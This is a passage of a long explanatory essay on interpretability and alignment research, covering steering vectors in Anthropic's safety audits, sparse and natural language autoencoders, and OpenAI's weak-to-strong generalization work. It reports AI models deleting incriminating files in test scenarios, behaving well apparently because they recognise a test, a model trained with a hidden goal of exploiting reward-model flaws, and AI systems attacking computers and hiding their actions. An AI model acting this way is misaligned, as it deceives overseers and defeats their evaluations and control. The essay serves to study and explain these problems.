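Anthropic used steering in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in September 2025. One test had 100 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence during a gap in record-keeping. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any, but in more than 80% it said that the situation looked like a test, which might be the only reason it behaved well.

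Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers checked this by suppressing the model's apparent awareness of being in a test. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts. One pair had a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and another about an AI talking with a user. Ten more vectors came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions in a model's activations.

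The researchers subtracted one vector at a time. Every vector made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, though most caused misbehaviour in 1–5% or in none. Ten random directions caused no misbehaviour, which is evidence that the misbehaviour the vectors caused did not come simply from disrupting the model.

In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that would incriminate it. With a vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted them without discussion. Anthropic notes that misbehaving without comment was unusual for the model, and that the steering might have somewhat damaged its reasoning.

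Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the audit as a success for simple methods. The tests had stopped measuring alignment, and steering partly fixed that. The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better.

The 8% is the highest result from 14 vectors, at strengths that Anthropic had adjusted to produce the largest visible effects without seriously damaging the model's output. It is therefore not the rate at which the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. Results also varied between tests. Suppression led to misbehaviour in only one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of the scenarios in a test about financial crime. But the audit did show that the original 0% was partly due to the model's awareness of being in a test.

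It is also a fairly good example of uptake. Anthropic employed some of the co-authors of both papers on steering language models, so the company had a connection to the method, but a different team, led by Jack Lindsey, ran the suppression experiments.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a later Claude model, and the underlying problem persists. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its activations also seemed to distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour.

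### Persona vectors and other uses

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Lindsey, built a system that automatically makes steering vectors for character traits. It takes a short description of a trait, such as malice or flattery, writes the contrasting prompts, and computes what they call a persona vector. They used these vectors to detect changes in a model's character during conversations and training.

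They also found that adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning made the model less likely to acquire the trait. Their explanation is that the vector already supplies the push that the training data would otherwise give, so the model itself does not have to change. Arb Research listed persona steering as a separate research area that year, alongside other kinds of steering.

Some people use steering vectors for problems unrelated to shard theory or to very capable AI. In *Shifting Perspectives* (2026), Siddique, Khalid and colleagues made eight vectors for social biases, such as those about age, gender and race. The vectors improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, the bias test that had supplied their examples. The gains were 8.3% on a second test and only 1% on a third.

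*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* proposes a use closer to alignment. It would add an honesty vector to a running model to correct dishonest behaviour, whatever the cause. Input and output filters can miss a problem that no user provoked, and protective training works only against threats that developers foresaw.

### Where steering falls short

Google DeepMind's attempt to steer Gemini was discouraging. Turner, who had joined the company, worked with Mark Kurzeja to make the model more truthful. Contrastive activation addition had done well on Gemini 1.0 but did not seem to work on Gemini 1.5. They instead trained a vector using a method related to DPO, which made correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

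At first this worked well. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the vector raised the score of one Gemini 1.5 model by 16 percentage points, while putting 256 example questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4. On an updated Gemini, the vector still raised the score by almost 18 points, to 92.6%, but the examples in the prompt now raised it to 95%. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one with written instructions. An apparent improvement on another test turned out to come from reversed answer labels. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result largely negative.

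The vector was as effective on TruthfulQA as before, but Gemini had become better at learning from its prompt, and prompting is easier for most users than changing activations. Whether a method is worth using therefore depends on the alternatives, which can improve quickly. Prompting and fine-tuning also generally beat steering on AxBench, a large benchmark for steering methods. Steering may keep an advantage where instructions don't help. For instance, telling a model that it is not in a test could make it more suspicious.

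Steering methods may also be unreliable. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three related methods on up to 36 models and found that results varied substantially. The original studies had used only a handful of models. They did not test contrastive activation addition, but the finding is a reason for caution about any steering method with good results on only one or two models.

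More capable models might also resist steering, though this is speculation so far. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares steering to a drug that clearly affects a person's thinking, but that the person can notice and resist. If models come to do the same, audits like Anthropic's could become less informative for the most capable models, which most need auditing.

### How the theory stalled

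Turner moved to experimental work at the end of 2022, before he had made any steering vectors. His stated reasons included the speed of AI progress and being tired of arguing on LessWrong.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, later wrote that he found shard theory frustrating because it was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated the common assumption among machine-learning researchers that a neural network is a collection of rules of thumb. In his view, the interesting question was how simple rules of thumb combine into agents that pursue long-term goals. He accused shard theorists of ignoring this question because they were so determined to show that agents are not perfectly rational maximisers.

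Turner replied that he had written about this question and had more theory to offer, but "got stuck and burned out before I could get past the 101-level content". People had told him that his ideas were obvious, or that they had thought of them first, when they did not seem to understand them. Theoretical progress also seemed less important when he had not yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions in real networks. He still defended the theory's content, saying that it was about how interlocking rules of thumb gradually build up intelligence, whereas he thought others assumed a heap of shallow statistical functions.

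Ngo seems to have been right about the theory's form. In 2024, Turner still thought it broadly correct, but wished he had called it a "frame" and stated its claims as clear propositions. He had earlier agreed that there was a substantial gap when another critic asked what happens between simple shards and full agents. The maze experiment does not settle the argument about the theory's content, because a collection of rules of thumb would also respond to how far away the cheese is.

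Another researcher complained on LessWrong that most of shard theory's true claims had already appeared elsewhere, mainly in work on how the brain predicts its inputs. The researcher added that the theory's new vocabulary hid this overlap and made it hard for people from other fields to contribute. The theory was therefore hard for outsiders to evaluate, whereas a machine-learning researcher could judge a steering vector by its score on a standard test.

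Shard theory still has some supporters. Turner helps lead a mentoring group for new alignment researchers, and its web page, MATS's *Team Shard*, credits the theory with helping to produce steering vectors and invites applicants to give it a firmer mathematical basis. In a forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor thought the theory described current language models fairly well. But he expected it to fail for the more intelligent systems it was meant to help align, because they might learn to pursue reward or a single goal.

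### Whether the method needed the theory

Turner has said that he would not have tried the maze project or its interventions without shard theory. The theory suggested that the network would contain several separate goals that researchers might be able to change individually. His account is good evidence of how he came to the idea, but it does not show that others needed the theory to reach it.

Others had come close. By 2013, researchers knew they could solve some word analogies by adding and subtracting the numbers that a network uses to represent words. In 2016, image researchers made faces smile by adding a "smile" direction to a network's representation of them. Nishant Subramani and colleagues used the term "steering vectors" for language models in 2022, and Mini and colleagues cite them for it. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method for making models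 more truthful. Without shard theory, steering vectors would probably have appeared at about the same time, though perhaps with less attention from alignment researchers.

Turner had hoped that steering vectors would in turn draw people to shard theory. As he remembers it, the researcher Andrew Critch advised him to do something that others could not, and to tell them about shard theory when they asked how. Steering vectors did attract attention, and Turner counts dozens of follow-up papers from 2023 and 2024. But people could use the method without asking about the theory, because the method is almost completely modular. It requires only that adding a direction to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour in a useful way, which anyone with access to the activations can check.

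The method's ease of use probably helped too. Subramani and colleagues had to run a separate search for every new vector, while Turner's group only had to run the model on two prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. Interest grew after the easier method appeared, as one would expect if ease of use affects adoption. However, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was also drawing many more researchers to language models, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the growth came from the method being easier.

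## Sparse autoencoders, and the aim of fully explaining neural networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came out of a much larger hope than the one modest assumption behind steering vectors. Researchers hoped to list all the meaningful directions in a network and work out how they combine to produce everything it does. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the main backers of this agenda, have since turned to more modest aims. People still use SAEs, including to study proteins and DNA.

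### The ambition

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the effort to understand the computational mechanisms behind what neural networks can do. The field's most ambitious goal is to break a network into parts people can understand and then describe how those parts interact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares this goal to an extremely accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

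A full explanation of a model's mechanisms might show what the model would do in any situation, not only in those that have been tested. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hoped the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* would be a step towards "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features guarantees that it will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

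The list would have to be nearly complete, because a partial list can reveal a worrying feature in a model but can't rule out others. The agenda's central assumption was therefore that networks consist of understandable parts and that researchers could find almost all of them.

### Superposition

The obvious candidates for these parts are neurons, the units that each compute one of a layer's activations, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

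*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether a text is in Korean. The network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. A layer with 1,000 activations can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network represents more than 1,000 features by letting their directions overlap.

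"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that very small networks can store more features than they have activations. One network was given five features to store in two activations. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

This arrangement makes the network's readings of the features less accurate. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, each of its neighbours appears to be present at strength cos 72°, or 0.31. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and treating negative results as zero, but this also lowers the real feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

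This fails if two features that are not neighbours are present together. They are 144° apart, so each reduces the other's reading by 0.81, to 0.19, and the subtraction removes both. The absent feature between them receives 0.31 from each, and reads 0.31 after the subtraction. The network would miss both features that are present and wrongly detect the absent one. Superposition is therefore only worthwhile when features are rarely present together.

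Larger networks have room for more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of activations. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. Storing features is also easier than computing with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes families of tasks for which a network needs more neurons to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

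### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the explanation, researchers might recover the features by finding a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any given set of activations. An SAE is a small separate network that learns such a set, its dictionary, from examples. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activations x into a list of strengths c, one for each direction:

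c = ReLU(Mx + b)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction in the dictionary and also a row of the matrix M. The offsets b are learned too, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by the constant α, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero.

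Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, 4) when a model reads about French cooking. The dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for cooking, (0, 1) for France, and (0.6, 0.8) for French cooking. Let α be 0.1.

| Strengths | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Cooking 3, France 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| French cooking 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
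| French cooking 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The encoder multiplies the activations by each direction, which gives 3 for cooking, 4 for France and 5 for French cooking. Adding offsets of −4, −4 and 0 leaves only French cooking above zero.

The last row shows that the penalty rewards slightly underestimating strengths, so some reconstruction error remains even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. The comparison between the second and third rows is more troubling, because the combined direction gives the lower total whether the network represents French cooking as one thing or two. A low loss therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the parts the network uses.

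SAEs existed before alignment researchers began using them. Earlier work had trained them directly on images, where they learned features such as edges (*Position*, 2025). Machine-learning researchers could therefore understand SAEs without learning a new theory, which had not been true of shard theory.

### The results of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models and scored the features automatically. Another language model read passages in which a feature was active, wrote a description of the feature, and used that description to predict where it would be active in other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of the first five features in one dictionary, a feature for the number 5 scored 0.57 and one for the letter W scored 0.55. A feature for legal terms scored only 0.19, and another had a negative score.

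On average, the SAE features scored far better than individual activations or the directions that older statistical methods found. But the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The researchers thought automatic scoring might be part of the reason, since features near the end of a network are often easier to explain by their effect on the output.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the feature was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. No single neuron responded in a similar way. An SAE on a second model, trained from a different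 random starting point, had a feature that closely matched the Arabic one.

The researchers chose the Arabic feature and several others because they were easy to analyse. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description, though they thought the match between the two models suggested that features are more than an accident of one network.

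The method also worked on much larger models. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model described itself as the bridge.

### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would give an understandable account of any activation. But the team had no list of a model's true features to check SAEs against. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team instead checked whether SAEs helped with a practical task that other people cared about, reasoning that SAEs should help if they had found something important about a network.

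The team chose to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples. The team expected a probe built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the examples.

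To make the test difficult, they trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe that used one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and did well on similar new examples, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

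The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and these too did worse on unfamiliar data, so the SAE had apparently discarded some of the information about harmful intent. The team could not tell whether SAEs were bad at learning the concept or the model had no single concept of harmful intent to find, but in either case SAEs were the wrong tool for this task.

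The team said this result alone would not have changed its plans, but other results supported the same conclusion. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes in difficult conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They reported in a summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that probes built on SAEs did not consistently beat simpler ones. Other researchers had tried to make a model unlearn dangerous biological knowledge by suppressing SAE features. This removed some knowledge, but its side effects were at least as bad as those of an existing method.

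The reconstructions also remained imperfect. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In December 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that the error showed "no signs of going away". The error is a much bigger problem for enumerative safety than for everyday uses, because nobody knows what the missing part contains.

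Smith and colleagues therefore gave SAE research a lower priority, and guessed that the field had put too much effort into it. By the end of 2025 the team had also dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main aim, though it still considered this one reasonable bet among several. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was harsher in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He thought the work on near-complete understanding had been essentially useless for the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a simple steering vector was enough.

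### What SAEs are good for

An SAE can find things nobody was looking for because, unlike a linear probe, it doesn't need examples labelled with a concept chosen in advance. Google DeepMind's team still recommends SAEs for this purpose. For instance, SAEs helped show that language models represent whether they know any facts about a particular person or thing.

SAEs have also helped to find a model's hidden goal. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and challenged four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs alongside other methods. But searching the model's training data by meaning, which does not require an SAE, also worked well.

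Smith and colleagues used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probes too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. SAEs are clearly useful for exploration, but it is less clear how often they are the only tool that would work.

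Anthropic was still using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in mid-2026. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as valuable for studying worrying behaviour but awkward in practice. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features, many of them about grammar or particular words.

One remedy was to average a model's activations over a whole message and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new one's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the new features as a description of a message 77% of the time, though they were worse for telling messages apart.

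### Proteins, genomes and free software

Biologists also train neural networks, and theirs are just as hard to understand. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that Meta had trained to predict missing parts of protein sequences. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules, compared with at most 46 neurons.

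One feature responded to a short pattern known as the Nudix box. It was also active on a protein that the researchers' database did not label as having the pattern. A second database confirmed that the pattern was there, so the SAE had in effect found a missing label.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had a similar experience with Evo 2, its model of DNA. Working with Goodfire, an interpretability company, it found a feature for viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. The feature was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store to recognise later infections.

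These researchers had an advantage over those who study language models, because they could compare the features with decades of laboratory findings. A match doesn't show that a feature is one of the network's real parts, but a biologist looking for unlabelled proteins doesn't need to know whether it is. It also doesn't matter much to the biologist if the SAE misses half of what the network represents.

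Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so ready-made ones make the method much easier to adopt. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, offered more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and SAELens, a free software library, lets users load them or train their own. Google DeepMind released a second suite in December 2025, months after making SAE research a lower priority. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, announced more SAEs in May 2026.

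This is good but imperfect evidence that sparse autoencoders have outlasted the agenda. Both biology projects began before Google DeepMind changed course, and Anthropic's continued use of them doesn't count because it helped to found the agenda. Neuronpedia's additions are better evidence because they came after the change and from outside both companies.

As modularity predicts, the tool, the software and the collections of trained SAEs have survived, while the claim that SAE features are a network's true parts has held up much less well. Smith and colleagues think SAEs are far from finding a definitive set of concepts, and doubt that one exists. They still want research on SAEs, but less of it devoted to reducing reconstruction error for its own sake, which made most sense for people who hoped to explain networks completely.

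### Natural language autoencoders, and Anthropic's change of course

Someone still has to work out what even a good SAE feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this step by replacing the list of feature strengths with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two language models. The first describes a set of activations in writing, and the second rebuilds the activations from that description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, using reinforcement learning for the first.

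Nothing in this objective requires the description to make sense, since two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore start the pair off with summaries of text, and use a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. They measure success as

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

so that 0 means guessing the average every time and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The initial training on summaries reaches 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6–0.8.

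Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

NLAs also invent details. For example, an NLA describing a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more reliable. To check that the descriptions reflect something the model uses, the researchers took a poem in which Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the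 model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

In a version of the hidden-goal challenge, AI agents with an NLA did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data. Anthropic released the code and several trained NLAs, which Neuronpedia hosts. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced the NLAs on Neuronpedia in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post that also announced the new SAEs.

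An NLA keeps one idea from SAEs, that a good description of activations should be enough to rebuild them. But it doesn't use a fixed dictionary, so it has no prospect of producing a complete list of parts.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. This had proved difficult, and the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It already uses tools that turn activations into text for some of its model monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

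Anthropic changed course only partly because the search for a full explanation had failed. Lindsey also writes that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. And after several incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide what they had done, the company needed to find out why. Anthropic might therefore have changed course even if the search had been going fairly well.

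### The case for continuing

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field gave up on neurons too early. He took part in the research that first suggested superposition. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image network in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. He and his colleagues had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the dog neurons. He now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published example.

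When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction (a neuron's output can be positive or negative), 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Bricken and colleagues had scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

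He thinks most neurons with several functions acquired them gradually, with each function growing out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the final result might think the combination was arbitrary.

If Cammarata is right, full explanation may be more achievable than it looked, but SAEs were a detour. Researchers could study a network's own neurons, with no reconstruction error. He presents this as a working hypothesis. The language-model figures come from preliminary checks and depend on how weak an activation one includes and what counts as a single job.

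Bricken and colleagues also argue that some neurons should respond to unrelated inputs even without superposition. They imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the network's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, whether or not the two have anything in common. Training would therefore favour the mixed neuron. Cammarata's figures suggest that this does not happen much in large networks, which have far more neurons to spare.

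Knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how neurons interact. And Qwen3-32B has over a million neurons, so if even 2–4% were unexplained, that would be tens of thousands, too many for the guarantee that enumerative safety was meant to provide.

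## Weak-to-strong generalization, and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Unless researchers can fully explain a network, people have to supervise it by judging what it does, and RLHF fails when they can't judge that. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to solve this problem for AI systems far more capable than people. The team lasted less than a year, but researchers elsewhere still use its best-known experiment, though some are interested in cheap training data rather than superhuman AI.

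### The four-year plan

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI would then use large amounts of computing power to scale up this research and align more capable systems step by step. The company gave itself four years and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team.

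The plan depended on people making the first automated researcher trustworthy enough to help align its successors. They would have to train it on some tasks they couldn't judge themselves. OpenAI proposed using other AI systems to help judge them, much as in amplification. It also wanted to study how models trained on tasks people can supervise generalise to tasks they can't, and this second line of work led to the experiment.

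Sutskever and Leike announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving, as Fortune (2024) reported. The team no longer existed three days later. The company said it had begun integrating the work more deeply with its research teams weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike, however, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

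Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team, by then about 25 people, never received anything close to its promised share. One said OpenAI had never decided how to calculate the 20%, so most of it could have come in the fourth year. Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

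Neither side said that the research had failed. The team's end is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it is weak evidence about whether the core bet was sound. Leike joined Anthropic that same month "to continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024) and listed weak-to-strong generalization among his new team's topics. Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI in 2025.

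### A weak teacher and a strong student

Nobody could study how people supervise superhuman AI, because none existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. For each task, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

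If the student does better than its weak teacher, that is weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student it trained gets 78%, and the copy trained on correct labels gets 90%. The PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.6, so the student has recovered 60% of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

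The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the teacher in this example had scored 88%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5. Calculating the PGR also requires correct labels, which people would not have for work they can't judge.

Burns and colleagues thought a strong model could do better than the teacher it was trained to copy because it might already have learned to do the task in its original training. The teacher's labels would then only have to indicate which task is wanted. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably also judge to some degree whether the code does what the user asked.

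### Language, chess and human preferences

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
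| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | More text-prediction training on the replies |

The confidence method gave the most striking result. It adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method made smaller students perform slightly worse, and no method worked well on every kind of task.

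In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap. Using each model's labels to train a slightly larger one reduced this problem. This method helped only a little with language and not at all with preferences.

The preference task had the worst results. It also matters most for alignment, because it is the reward-modelling step of RLHF. Extra text-prediction training added 10–20 percentage points. The researchers reached 30–40% only by also stopping training at the best moment, which they identified using the correct labels. They concluded that simple RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

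Stopping training early helped because students gradually learned their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student often improved at first, then started getting worse well before it had seen all the examples once.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

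student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

Suppose that red and blue parcels are equally common and all weigh 10 kg. The teacher predicts 13 kg for red ones and 9 kg for blue ones, so its error is (3² + 1²) / 2, or 5. The student already represents colour as irrelevant to weight, so it can only give one answer for all parcels. The answer closest to the teacher's labels is 11 kg, which gives the student an error of 1. The misfit is (2² + 2²) / 2, or 4, which equals the drop in error from 5 to 1.

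The proof is geometric. Training picks the answer available to the student that is nearest to the teacher's. If the truth is also available, and so is any blend of two available answers, then the lines from the student's answer to the teacher's and to the truth meet at 90° or more. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

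The blending condition holds if developers adjust only a network's last layer, but usually fails if they retrain the whole network. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) partly relaxed the condition and extended the result to classification, the kind of task in most of OpenAI's tests.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) started instead from the idea that a mislabelled example often has many close neighbours with correct labels, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student that treats neighbours alike can't copy the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong, so it tends to correct the mistake.

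They tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher. It called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label otherwise. On the negative reviews it labelled, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time, and the student was wrong at most 4% of the time across five training runs. On the positive reviews it labelled, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%, so the student showed no such improvement. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that the teacher couldn't label.

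Later work has looked at how much teaching is best. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training the student for too long. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied linear regression with a student no more powerful than its teacher. They proved that the student can still outperform the teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in the right range. It learns too little from fewer examples, and with more it also learns the teacher's random errors. They cite a large study of language models in which extra teacher-labelled examples also eventually removed the student's advantage.

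### Whether people make the same kind of mistakes

The main objection to the experiment is that a weak model's errors may not resemble a person's. In the parcel example, the student removed only the part of the error that depended on colour. If the teacher had predicted 13 kg for every parcel, the student would have copied that prediction exactly and gained nothing. The results therefore depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes as well as the number.

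Burns and colleagues raised this problem themselves. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human judgements might learn to reproduce those judgements, including the errors. Today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting the outputs of small models. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, which is encouraging only if the same would hold for human errors.

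They also worried that the tasks were too familiar. Their models had learned from text written by people who could already do most of these tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge might never appear in text. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a newer vision model that had been trained without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet. This result addresses the worry about familiar tasks, but AlexNet's errors aren't human errors either. One suggestion for further work was to have eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models.

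*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) made the difficulty more precise for several weak teachers. In one of its examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The paper also describes two situations that can't be told apart without correct labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data. When a student is trained on a certain teacher's labels, its squared error is 3 points lower than the teacher's in one situation and 1 point higher in the other. A few correct labels can distinguish the two situations, but people may lack these when they supervise a superhuman system.

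### What outsiders adopted

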